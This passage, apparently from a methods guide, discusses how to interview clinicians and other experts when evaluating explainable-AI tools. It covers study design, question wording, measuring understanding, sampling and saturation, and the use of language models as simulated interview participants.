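The third theme was "perception of credibility". The oncologists didn't trust the 61% on its own. The similar patients reassured some of them, but others decided that those patients weren't similar at all. For the complex case, one oncologist rejected the comparison because the patients had received different treatment and surgery. Several wanted the display to put the most important characteristics first, instead of giving minor conditions the same prominence as major ones.

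Under "perception of utility", oncologists said the score was clear but didn't help them choose a treatment. Four found the system useful as it was. Six couldn't see it fitting into their working day, but four of those said they would use it if the developers made changes. Three would recommend it to a colleague.

The last theme was "frozen vs. dynamic". Oncologists wanted a calculator in which they could change the treatment and see how the predicted risk changed. The request shows what they need, but granting it could be dangerous. Because doctors don't choose treatments at random, a model trained on past records can predict relapse among patients who received chemotherapy and still be wrong about how chemotherapy would affect a particular patient's risk.

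### What the oncology study left out

The oncologists looked at two displays and commented on them, but they had no task, such as deciding on a treatment or estimating the risk themselves. Ericsson and Simon's case for thinking aloud depends on people voicing the thoughts they need for a task, so it offers little support here. The prompt, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?", may also have invited opinions. It is very close to "Tell me what you think", which the guide advises against because people hear it as a request for an opinion. Much of what the oncologists said was opinion, such as that the tool was a good idea or would suit research better than daily work. The results are best read as first impressions of a prototype.

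The displays were also static mock-ups. The oncologists could not sort the characteristics, hide the minor ones or open a similar patient's record, so some complaints about clutter may be about the static display rather than explanation by example. Sessions took 13 to 18 minutes. If that includes the warm-up of about five minutes, the oncologists had around ten minutes for two patients and seven questions. Their confusion on first seeing an explanation is useful to know about, but it might have disappeared by the tenth patient.

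Language was another difficulty. The oncologists worked mainly in Spanish, but eight of them thought aloud in English. Anjara and colleagues acknowledge that using English may have limited what these eight could express. The other two answered in Spanish, and the project's manager translated their transcripts. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the two Italian clinicians who thought aloud did so in Italian. It is better for participants to use their own language, even if that means finding an interviewer who speaks it.

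The most serious omission is that nobody tested whether the oncologists could spot a wrong prediction. The model is 68% accurate, so it is wrong about roughly one patient in three. The display didn't show the accuracy, and Anjara and colleagues don't report whether either of the two predictions was right. The oncologist who rejected the comparison for the complex patient may therefore have caught an error or dismissed a sound prediction. An oncologist who found everything clear and credible may have believed something false.

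Anjara and colleagues concluded that the developers had learned more from the sessions than from several months of collecting requirements from clinicians. That may be true, but it doesn't show that thinking aloud was the reason. The earlier work involved two oncologists and no prototype, and most people find it easier to criticise a screen in front of them than to imagine one.

### Real work or prepared cases

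Watching real work is the better way to find out what people need. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers observed clinicians using a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The developers had expected to provide technical explanations of the model. But when the clinicians disagreed about an infant, they gathered round the video, which gave the developers the idea of showing which snippets carried the higher risk so that clinicians could watch them and judge for themselves. A prepared case with a technical explanation already on the screen might never have revealed this.

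Real patients differ, though, so if one doctor follows the AI and another ignores it, the difference may be due to the patients. Giving every doctor the same prepared cases rules this out. Sivaraman and colleagues used both methods. They first joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, without showing them any AI, and learned that doctors most wanted help with complex patients. They then gave all 25 doctors in the second study the same four complex cases. This let them compare how doctors reasoned about the same patient, but it did not show whether doctors would open the tool on a busy morning.

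### Correct predictions or planted errors

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes only if the study includes errors. This applies both to doctors reviewing predictions and to data scientists looking for faults in a dataset. A study that uses only correct predictions can still show whether people understand an explanation and can find what they need in it.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians each saw five correct and five incorrect predictions. They knew that some were wrong, but on average they agreed with 86%. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the incorrect ones. Some of this agreement may have been reasonable, because an "incorrect" prediction was one that differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggested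 that many of these were borderline cases. A planted error is most informative if independent experts agree beforehand that it is an error.

A session also needs enough wrong predictions to show whether the participant can spot errors. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, deliberately included wrong predictions when they tested a working tool with 16 clinicians. At one hospital the model was right about eight of the ten patients, and each clinician used the tool for only five of them. On average, a clinician there would have seen one wrong prediction while using the tool, which is too few to judge that person's ability to spot errors.

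The order of the predictions matters as well. The hospitalisation study put all the correct predictions first, so that early mistakes wouldn't turn clinicians against the explanations. But *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people who saw the system's strengths early made more errors later, while people who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two larger experiments, with 713 people in total, where the order was not a significant problem. Those participants were correcting the explanations of a fictional image classifier, so the result may not apply to doctors making decisions. Mixing correct and incorrect predictions, and varying their order between participants, is easy and avoids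 having to guess which order is best.

### With or without a tutorial

Anjara and colleagues gave almost no instruction, so their results show what oncologists make of the display when they first see it. Zhu and colleagues gave clinicians a scripted ten-minute tutorial on a sample patient and warned them that the AI could be wrong, so their results are more relevant if the hospital will train its staff.

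Participants' correct statements are weaker evidence of understanding after a tutorial. If the trainer has just said that the bars show contributions to the prediction, a doctor who says the same may only be repeating it. Applying the idea to a new patient is better evidence. A tutorial also makes bad results harder to interpret. In the hospitalisation study, clinicians gave their lowest ratings to the Bayesian network, a model that displays how its variables depend on one another. The researchers could not tell whether the explanation was poor or their training video was inadequate.

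### One explanation or several

A session that tests one explanation leaves time to follow a misunderstanding through several patients. Testing two or more lets participants compare them, and people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a chart after seeing another. But what participants learn from the first explanation helps them with the second, so researchers should rotate the order across participants.

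Rotating the order of explanations doesn't separate their effects if participants answer the key question only after seeing them all. In the hospitalisation study, clinicians saw three explanations for each patient in random order, but said whether they agreed with the prediction only after seeing all three. The study can therefore compare how clear they found each explanation, but not how much each one affected their agreement.

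Sivaraman and colleagues avoided this by showing each doctor a different display for each patient. Every doctor saw three of seven AI displays and treated one patient without AI, which produced five or six decisions for each tested combination of display and patient. That is too few to measure an effect precisely, but researchers can still find patterns that participants don't report. For one patient, doctors who saw diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) mentioned on the display were more likely to give them, even though the doctors gave differing accounts of how the AI had influenced them.

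## What questions should be asked?

The interviewer has to ask, without suggesting answers, how the doctor reads the readmission chart, what puzzles her about it and what she would do next for the patient. She can answer these questions, but she can't say whether the chart changed her decision.

### From a research question to a question set

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the chart helps doctors decide who needs a nurse's visit. The researcher first divides this question into dimensions, the separate things that could go right or wrong, such as whether doctors read the bars correctly, whether the bars fit what they know about the patient, and whether the chart shows them anything they can act on. A dimension is worth including if the answer would change what the hospital does. Doctors who misread the bars need a clearer chart, while doctors who read them correctly but find nothing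 to act on may need another kind of explanation.

Each dimension has a main question, which the interviewer asks everyone in the same words. For reading, it could be "Talk me through what you take from this chart." For action, it could be "What would you do next for this patient?" Follow-ups are optional. If the doctor goes through all the bars without mentioning the average of 15, the interviewer can ask where the chart starts from. If she has already explained it, asking again wastes time and suggests to her that her answer was wrong.

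Only answers to the main questions can be counted fairly, since the interviewer may ask a follow-up of some doctors and not others. Broad questions should also come before narrow ones, which can draw attention to a particular bar in a chart.

### Faulty questions and repairs

Questions are often flawed because they suggest the answer (leading), ask two things at once (double-barrelled) or ask people to predict their own behaviour (hypothetical). The faulty examples below come from Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' list of questions that healthcare studies asked participants. They are questionnaire items, but they would cause the same problems in an interview.

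| Fault | Question as asked | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "Does the explanation provided add towards your trust of model predictions?" | "What do you make of this prediction, now that you have seen the explanation?" |
| Double-barrelled | "The explanation of the prediction is clear and reasonable" | "What do you take from this explanation?" Then: "How does it compare with your own view of the patient?" |
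| Hypothetical | "Will you use it if finally implemented?" | "Tell me about the last discharge you were unsure of. What did you look at?" Then: "Where would this have come in, if anywhere?" |

The last rewording still ends with a hypothetical question, which is hard to avoid when the tool is a prototype. But the doctor has just described a real case, so she is less likely to answer as if everyone on the ward had time to read charts.

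Trust questions vary so much that their answers are hardly comparable. One study in the review asked "Do you trust in AI?" and another asked "What is your trust level in this AI model?" A third asked whether participants trusted the AI to grade injuries correctly, which is about accuracy at one task. Eye specialists had to say whether they trusted a predicted measurement enough to use it in their decisions, which is closer to reliance. Another item, "XAI increases clinicians' trust in machine decisions", is about other people's trust. Another is a statement that the participant trusts the system because it refers to standard scales, so someone who trusts it for a different reason has no good answer.

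Most of the studies wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused a question from an earlier study. Interview questions can be too broad. The participants who were asked whether they trusted "in AI" talked about AI in general, so the researchers learned nothing about trust in the system being tested. In six other studies, trust came up in the qualitative analysis although nobody had asked about it directly.

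### Starting from what users ask

A researcher who writes all the questions alone may miss what users care about. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a list of questions that people ask about AI systems, known as the XAI question bank. They began with the explanation methods that already existed and worked out which questions each could answer. This gave them nine categories. For the patient with a 38% risk, the questions might be:

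- What data did the model learn from?
- What does the 38% mean, and what is it for?
- How often is the model wrong?
- How does it weigh things up in general?
- Why did this patient get 38%?
- Why isn't she below the 30% threshold?
- What would happen if her kidney function improved?
- What would have to change for her not to be flagged?
- How much could change and leave her flagged?

They then interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. Each practitioner listed the questions users asked before seeing cards with the prepared questions, so the cards couldn't influence the list. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 into five new kinds of question. The bank is therefore a good record of what designers at one company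 hear from users, but users did not take part in the study.

An interviewer can use the bank in a similar way. She shows the doctor only the 38%, asks what he would want to know before acting on it, and afterwards sorts his questions into the bank's categories. Reading the bank aloud would bias his answers, since few people will say they don't care about a model's accuracy once somebody has mentioned it. In Liao and colleagues' mapping, feature contributions mainly answer "why", counterfactuals can answer "what would have to change", and rules can answer "what could change and leave the result the same". If most doctors ask how often the model is wrong, a better bar chart of feature contributions won't answer them.

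The reasons behind a question are worth asking about. One designer in the study worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users wanted to know why a delivery would be late so they could tell whether they could do anything about it. They couldn't change the weather, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the question bank into a method for designing explanations. A design team collects users' questions, uses them to choose an explanation method, and then designs and evaluates the explanation against the same questions. The questions give designers, who may not know what SHAP is, and engineers, who may never have met a user, something they can both discuss. An interviewer can also return to them at the end of an interview. If the doctor asked at the start what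 would bring the patient below 30%, the interviewer can ask whether he now knows.

Researchers can also borrow questions from other studies. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) drew on the question bank and three earlier papers for its interviews with 30 healthcare workers.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The best-known ready-made set of questions is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). People rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation, such as that they understand it and that it has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals. Other statements concern how to use the system and how accurate it is. The statement on trust is better than most of the trust questions in the healthcare review, because people rate whether the explanation helps them judge when to trust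 the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which ones were essential. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation, so without it, a participant who politely agrees with everything gives the explanation the highest possible score.

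In a small test of whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of things such as cruise control. The good versions scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, a large gap but not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad versions were sparse and partly wrong, with irrelevant details added, so we can learn little from the test about explanations that look fine but mislead.

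The bigger limitation is that Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and people can feel that way about an explanation that contains no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) demonstrated this with 189 Americans who had to choose the best age for invented people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group got an explanation with useful information, another got one that told them nothing new, and the third got none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

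Participants rated the empty explanations about as satisfying as the useful ones, on questions similar to Hoffman and colleagues'. But those who received useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than those who received empty explanations or none. Their average error was also clearly lower than that of the group with empty explanations, though their advantage over the group with none could have been due to chance. Participants were learning a task rather than judging an AI's advice, but the result is still a strong reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of understanding.

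Asking people to rate several qualities may not produce independent ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for qualities such as completeness, trust and feasibility, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Explanations that are good in one way may tend to be good in others, or people may form one overall impression and base every rating on it.

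### Fifteen heart specialists and three explanations

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* turned the scale into open interview questions. The researchers were developing a system to warn cardiologists when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen suddenly. The system is meant to use a wearable patch that measures seven blood values. The patch wasn't ready, so they trained a model on laboratory results from 118 hospital patients. They chose one patient and explained the same prediction with SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors. Two senior cardiologists checked that the case and the explanations were plausible.

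The fifteen participants were twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. Eight had never used AI at work. Participants received a short introduction to each explanation before discussing it, so the study doesn't show how well they would have understood the explanations without it. One of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have made some participants less critical of it.

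The guide's seven dimensions all correspond to items on the scale. The only item without a counterpart is the general one about whether the explanation is satisfying. The table paraphrases the main questions and gives the number of positive passages in the transcripts, with the number of people they came from in brackets.

| Dimension | Main question, in paraphrase | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
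|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | How far does this improve your understanding of the prediction? | 18 (14) | 16 (12) | 12 (10) |
| Sufficiency | How is the level of detail, and where would you want more? | 13 (10) | 11 (11) | 10 (10) |
| Completeness | What else would you need for a full picture of how the model decided? | 12 (10) | 10 (8) | 5 (5) |
| Actionability | Imagining our portal in your daily work, how far does this convey how to use the prediction? | 16 (12) | 9 (9) | 11 (10) |
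| Usefulness | How useful is this for your goals or your decisions about patients? | 13 (10) | 12 (10) | 11 (11) |
| Accuracy | What do you learn from this about how reliable the prediction is? | 12 (9) | 9 (8) | 4 (4) |
| Trust | How far does this help you recognise when to trust the model and when to be wary? | 12 (11) | 13 (12) | 8 (7) |

Optional follow-up questions invited negative answers, for example about what had remained unclear or what made the participant uncertain. This was a good idea, because several of the main questions encourage a favourable answer. The comprehension question assumes some improvement, the actionability question is hypothetical, and the accuracy question assumes that the explanation contains information about reliability. Nine people answered the accuracy question positively for SHAP, although a chart of contributions doesn't show how often the model is right.

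The interview guide had seven main questions for each of three explanations, or 21 in total. The interviews lasted between 27 and 43 minutes, so even the longest allowed only about two minutes per question, and some of that time went to the introduction and the patient's case. A shorter guide would have left more time to follow up misunderstandings.

The first participant saw SHAP, then counterfactuals, then Anchors, and the researchers rotated which explanation came first for later participants. They say they couldn't plan a fully balanced order because they didn't know how many people would take part. They could have come close by cycling through all six possible orders until recruitment ended. Rotation also doesn't solve the problem of using the same patient throughout. By the third explanation, participants already knew which blood values had counted most, which could make that explanation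 seem easy to follow or pointless.

The researchers coded the transcripts in two steps. They first sorted passages by explanation and dimension and marked them as positive or negative. They then created codes for what the scale had missed, such as whether the explanation agreed with the participant's own judgement, how quickly the participant could read it, and signs of misunderstanding (coded as "value unclear"). Both researchers coded the same eight interviews independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). After settling their differences, they divided the other seven interviews between them.

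Counting both passages and people mattered because the two counts rank the tools differently. On usefulness, SHAP has the most passages with 13, followed by counterfactuals with 12 and Anchors with 11. Counted by people, Anchors leads with 11, against ten for each of the others. The differences are too small to mean much, but a talkative participant can clearly change the order. The two counts are also easy to confuse. The researchers write that five respondents were positive about the completeness of Anchors and eleven were negative, which adds up to 16, although there were only 15 respondents. Eleven is the number of negative passages, which came from ten people.

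Participants' comments are more informative than the counts. They liked SHAP's bars and colours because they could take them in quickly, but wanted to see normal ranges and changes over time. Seven of the 15 found the counterfactuals, a table of numbers, slow to read. One cardiologist pointed out that a sodium level in the table would be fatal, and worried that someone might give a transfusion because the table linked higher haemoglobin to lower risk. Ten thought the Anchors rule, which used only two blood values, was too simple. Eight wanted a combination of explanations.

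At the end, participants ranked the three explanations. SHAP had an average rank of 1.26, counterfactuals 2.20 and Anchors 2.53. Twelve people put SHAP first and ten put Anchors last, although two put Anchors first. Ranking forces people to choose, so it separated the explanations much more clearly than the answers about usefulness did. But it measures only which explanation people prefer.

### Saying "I understand"

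Fourteen of the 15 participants said that SHAP improved their understanding, but seven showed confusion about what its values meant. Only one participant didn't report an improvement, so at least six of those seven had said that SHAP helped them understand.

They weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Several found the axis labels and units unclear until the interviewer explained them, and may have been describing their understanding afterwards. The question was also about the prediction rather than the chart. A cardiologist who sees the longest bar beside NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, has learned something about the prediction even if she doesn't understand the units.

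Another possibility is that the chart felt clear because its content was familiar. Ten people said that SHAP agreed with their own clinical judgement, and one said the top bar was what he would have guessed at first glance. Someone who already agrees with the chart can feel they understand it after reading only the labels. The study can't separate these possibilities because nobody checked whether participants who said the chart helped could read it correctly.

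Seven is also probably too low, because the "value unclear" code picks up only confusion that participants revealed, and a person who confidently misreads a chart may never reveal it. Six people at first mistook the rows of the counterfactual table for measurements of the patient over time, when they were separate what-if scenarios. A doctor who made this mistake without voicing it could have concluded that the patient was getting better and then said that the table was clear.

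Most healthcare studies would miss such a mistake. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 33 that evaluated understanding. Of these, 17 relied only on participants' own reports, and just two tested understanding with a questionnaire. *EXMOS* is a useful model because the 70 healthcare workers in a separate study both rated how well they understood the system and answered questions with right and wrong answers.

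### Questions that make people show it

The simplest alternative to "Do you understand this?" is to ask for a restatement. The interviewer might say, "A colleague is taking over this patient and hasn't seen the chart. What would you tell her about it?" Hoffman and colleagues suggest scoring such answers by breaking an expert's explanation into separate claims and counting how many the participant includes. For the readmission chart, these claims would include that the bars start from an average of 15% and that a long bar means a large effect on the model's estimate. The researcher should also list likely errors, such as saying that past admissions caused 12 points of the patient's risk, because a doctor can mention every correct claim and still make such an error.

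A fluent person can restate an explanation just by repeating its labels. Predicting what the model would do in a changed case is harder without understanding the explanation. Suppose the doctor has seen the Anchors rule about two or more admissions and poor kidney function. The interviewer asks whether the model would probably still flag the patient if she were 60 instead of 74. Anyone who has understood the rule will say yes, because the rule doesn't depend on age.

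The same task needs more care with SHAP. If the interviewer asks what the patient would score with one admission instead of two, the doctor may subtract the 12 points and answer 26%. In the invented example, the model would give 29%. Subtracting the points gives the wrong answer because SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, not with herself after one admission fewer. The best answer is that the chart doesn't show this score. The question is worth including because a doctor who knows what a chart doesn't show is much less likely to misuse it. Hoffman and colleagues advise asking people why they made a prediction and how confident they are in it, which helps distinguish a lucky guess from a sound answer.

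The interviewer can also show three written readings of the chart, one of them wrong, and ask which one the doctor would correct. This takes little time and suits people who feel awkward lecturing an interviewer. It should come after the restatement because it reveals that there is a mistake to find.

Using two of these tasks is better than using one. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people drew good diagrams of a system but were no better at predicting what it would do. People can also run a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding how it works.

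Like any request for an explanation, these questions can improve people's understanding of the chart, and a test can also lower their confidence. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rated their understanding of an AI's explanations lower after being tested on it. A researcher who also wants a rating should therefore collect it before the test, or both before and after to see how much it falls. If participants then need help with the chart, as several of the heart specialists did, the researcher can check whether the help worked by asking for a second restatement, about a different patient.

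## Who should take part, and how many?

Suppose about 60 doctors at the hospital discharge heart-failure patients, and the researcher has time to interview ten of them about the readmission chart. Which doctors she interviews will affect her results at least as much as how many she interviews.

### Choosing people

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as the first ten doctors to answer an email. In purposive sampling, the researcher decides in advance what participants should have in common and how they should differ, then looks for people who fit. For the chart, she might want doctors who discharge heart-failure patients every week, including a junior, a consultant and someone who ignores the software. The last of these is easy to leave out, because people who dislike a tool seldom volunteer for a 40-minute session with it.

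Many studies mix the two. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals about how they rank explanations against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed. Participants had to have worked in or for the financial sector and spent at least six months using or helping to develop an AI system. These criteria are purposive, but the researchers recruited through their project's network, social media and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. They acknowledge that the sample leans towards European institutions, where strict regulation may make explanations seem more important.

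Hospital researchers often depend on a gatekeeper, someone who controls access to participants and can unintentionally skew the sample. If a researcher asks a head of department for "a few doctors", the head may choose the ones who like computers. It is better if the head forwards the invitation to everyone eligible and the researcher reports how many declined. In the oncology study, nine of the 20 oncologists invited did not take part, and they may have been the least interested in AI.

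People who helped build the tool should not count as participants. They already know what the bars in the chart mean, so they can't show whether a newcomer would understand it, and they may want the tool to succeed. Anjara and colleagues left one oncologist who had helped build the tool out of their analysis for this reason. People like this are more useful for piloting the session or checking the cases.

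### Checking that participants have the right expertise

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, wanted to compare how expert and novice data scientists use SHAP. They advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn, gave people a test of AI knowledge with right and wrong answers, and received 400 high scores. But when the team began interviewing, they found that most of these participants knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. A second scale, on which people rated their own knowledge, didn't help because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

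The team discarded the whole round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry Slack channels and LinkedIn groups, and snowball sampling from trusted contacts. This time 290 people replied, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study. Participants kept their cameras on, and before the task they described how they usually work and what they did on their most recent project.

A chatbot can probably pass a test about AI, and payment gives people a reason to use one. If the first round had stayed in the study, some transcripts would have contained a chatbot's output about SHAP charts rather than a participant's own interpretation. An anonymous questionnaire might never have revealed the chatbot use, but people find it hard to fake knowledge when an interviewer keeps asking about their last project.

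A drawback of the new approach is that people recruited through universities and trusted contacts tend to resemble one another. Everyone in the final sample was between 21 and 30. "Expert" meant a score of at least 67%, a cut-off the team chose partly to get two groups of similar size. So the main finding, that curiosity drives novices while experts are more cautious, may not hold for someone with 20 years of experience.

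### Interviewing until nothing new comes up

The usual advice is to keep interviewing until saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new codes (labels for passages of transcript) or no new understanding. But funders and ethics committees want a number in advance. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to supply one in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, using 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how accurately people report their sexual behaviour. They coded the interviews six at a time. The 30 from Ghana produced 109 codes, of which 80 had appeared in the first six interviews and 100 in the first twelve, and the 30 from Nigeria added five more.

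After twelve interviews, only one of the 36 most frequent codes was missing, but about one in six of the less frequent codes was still missing. That gap could be serious when testing an explanation tool, because the most dangerous misreading may be rare.

*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviewed 16 such tests on sets of interviews. Leaving out a few extreme results, most of the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. The smallest number was five, in a study that looked only for broad categories. One study needed up to 24 because its researchers wanted to understand every issue fully, not just hear it mentioned.

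In most of these studies, the participants were similar to one another and the aims were narrow, and Hennink and Kaiser warn against treating their range as a standard sample size. Evite and colleagues cite the range to justify their 20 interviews. That number may have been enough, but the range doesn't establish it, because their participants included executives, developers and regulators from several regions.

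Another weakness of measuring saturation after a study has finished is that every study has found 100% of its own codes by the last interview, however few people took part. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) points out this problem and suggests comparing the number of new codes in later interviews with the number found in a fixed starting set. If the first five doctors produce 40 codes and the next two add one, the new information is 1/40, or 2.5%. A researcher can stop there if they set a threshold of 5%, but not if they required no new codes.

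Even then, saturation applies only to what participants were shown and asked. Anjara and colleagues claimed saturation early, but all their oncologists had looked at the same two patients. With a third patient, even the first participant might have raised new complaints.

### Objections to saturation

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject saturation for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers develop themes by interpreting the data. Saturation assumes that the transcripts contain a fixed set of meanings and that researchers can find them all. If meaning depends partly on who is reading, a new reading is always possible. Braun and Clarke also argue that saturation comes early in these tests because the codes are shallow and often follow the interview questions. They suspect that researchers often choose a sample size for practical reasons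 and claim saturation afterwards to satisfy reviewers. Other researchers have cited them as recommending at least 12 interviews, but Braun and Clarke say they never did.

Their objection is stronger for a question like how a doctor feels about answering to a machine, which has no fixed list of answers. The ways of misreading a bar chart are much more concrete, so it is reasonable to ask whether new ones are still appearing in the interviews.

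*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) proposed information power as an alternative. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a smaller sample may be enough if the study has a narrow aim, participants with very specific experience, an established theory, good conversations and an analysis that concentrates on individual cases. Eight doctors who discharge heart-failure patients every week might be plenty for testing one chart, but too few for a study of what hospital staff think about AI. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't produce a number, and a researcher could use it to defend almost any sample size.

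The number of participants needed also depends on whether a study asks for knowledge or opinions. Guest, Bunce and Johnson cite calculations that as few as four people can give very accurate information about a subject they know well, because experts tend to agree about their own field. Four experts might therefore be enough to judge whether a blood value is plausible, but not whether doctors would welcome the chart.

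### What the arithmetic shows

Usability testers use a formula for the narrower question of how likely a study is to reveal a particular problem. If the problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that one participant avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one runs into it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Testers often assume that p, the chance that one user encounters a given problem, is 0.31, an average from tests of ordinary software in the early 1990s. The chance that five users all fail to encounter such a problem is 0.69^5, or about 0.16, so five users reveal about 84% of problems of this kind. The formula also works for opinions: if one expert in five holds a view, the chance of hearing it at least once in ten interviews is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

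| Share of people affected | 3 participants | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Few participants may notice a serious problem. In the heart-failure study, one of the 15 noticed the fatal sodium level in the counterfactual table. If only one specialist in 15 would notice it, a panel of five has a 29% chance of including such a person.

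These figures are probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that participants are sampled randomly and independently, and that anyone who has the problem will reveal it. Doctors who trained together may share blind spots, and some misreadings never show up in an interview. Hearing a view once also may not be enough to understand it. Guest, Namey and Chen cite a calculation that if one person in ten holds a view, a researcher needs to interview 29 people for an 80% chance of hearing it twice.

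Hennink and Kaiser reject such formulas for planning interviews, saying they give the choice of sample size "a misleading veil of scientific authenticity". They are right that researchers seldom know p beforehand and rarely sample at random, but the formula is useful for estimating what a study could easily have missed. Even under its generous assumptions, ten interviews have a 35% chance of missing a problem that affects one doctor in ten.

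Estimating how common a problem is takes far more people. Seven of the ten oncologists in Anjara and colleagues' study said they were confused or misled once they saw the explanation. Even if they had been a random sample of all oncologists, the share of oncologists who would feel the same could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either way would have taken roughly 80 people. The true uncertainty is wider still, because the participants were volunteers from one hospital.

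A small sample can prove that a problem exists. If one doctor misreads the +12 as a cause, the chart can mislead doctors that way. Her comments may also show why she misread it, perhaps because a label used the word "contribution". The developers can fix the label without knowing whether it misleads 5% of doctors or 50%. But ten trouble-free sessions wouldn't show that the chart is safe. And if four of five consultants read it correctly but only two of five juniors did, the groups would be too small to conclude that consultants understand it better.

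Evite and colleagues asked participants to rank the five priorities but ran no statistics on the rankings, because such a small purposive sample couldn't support the precision that statistics would suggest. Instead, they used the rankings to prompt participants to explain their reasons.

### A panel of three

Some tools are so specialised that even ten suitable people are hard to find. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool in individual think-aloud interviews with three people. XALIGN shows feature contributions from three methods alongside rules from the same model, so that users can see where the explanations disagree. The model in the test predicted when a weather simulation and real observations would differ about ice in clouds.

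Two participants were visualisation experts and the third was an expert in meteorological data. They learned to use the tool on a set of loan applications. They then did tasks to check whether they could read the display, answered open questions about the weather data, rated several statements and gave feedback.

All three participants could identify the features driving the predictions, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explainable AI, found it harder to connect the rules with the feature contributions. Participants also wanted to compare the model's three possible predictions side by side, so the team added a tab for this.

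These are good results for three sessions, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues make mostly modest claims about them. They call the study preliminary and describe the results as initial feedback, not evidence of long-term use. They acknowledge that they didn't compare XALIGN with another tool or test the new tab. Only one participant knew meteorology, so the sample for problems that affect only meteorologists was one person, and they acknowledge that a study with meteorologists is still necessary.

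The paper's claims about over-trust are less careful. All three participants agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and the abstract reports that they found it useful for this. But they were predicting their own behaviour, and the sessions did not test whether they would reject a wrong prediction. Their agreement is also weak evidence about other experts. Even if only half of such experts held this view, three chosen at random would all agree one time in eight.

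### Can a language model take part instead?

Because experts such as doctors are so scarce, researchers may want to practise their interviews on a language model first. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Rehearsim, a system that builds imaginary participants from published research and has language models answer the interview questions in character. Of the 21 researchers who tried it, 17 changed their study's scope, participants or questions. One, who was studying how students order food through an app, realised from a simulated student's answer that her question assumed people already knew what they wanted to eat.

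The main weakness was that the simulated participants were too helpful. Nine of the 21 researchers worried that the simulations made interviewing too easy or lacked the difficulties of a real conversation. One said the answers covered everything she wanted to hear, so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions. A fluent answer from a language model hides the fault in a vague question, which the interviewer would discover if a real doctor replied, "it's fine, I suppose".

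The researchers' own impressions were a poor guide to what had improved. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the aspects of the interview plans that researchers rated differently afterwards were the ones they had revised. Ratings and revisions matched in 52% of comparisons, little better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In most mismatches, a researcher's rating of an aspect had changed but the researcher had not revised it. The study also had no comparison group, so rereading the questions for an hour might have helped as much.

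Rehearsim may be less suited to explanation tools because it works from text. Two of the four researchers who changed nothing had wanted feedback on systems they had designed, but they found that the simulation lacked the context to provide it. A colleague who has never seen the readmission chart would probably be a better practice participant.

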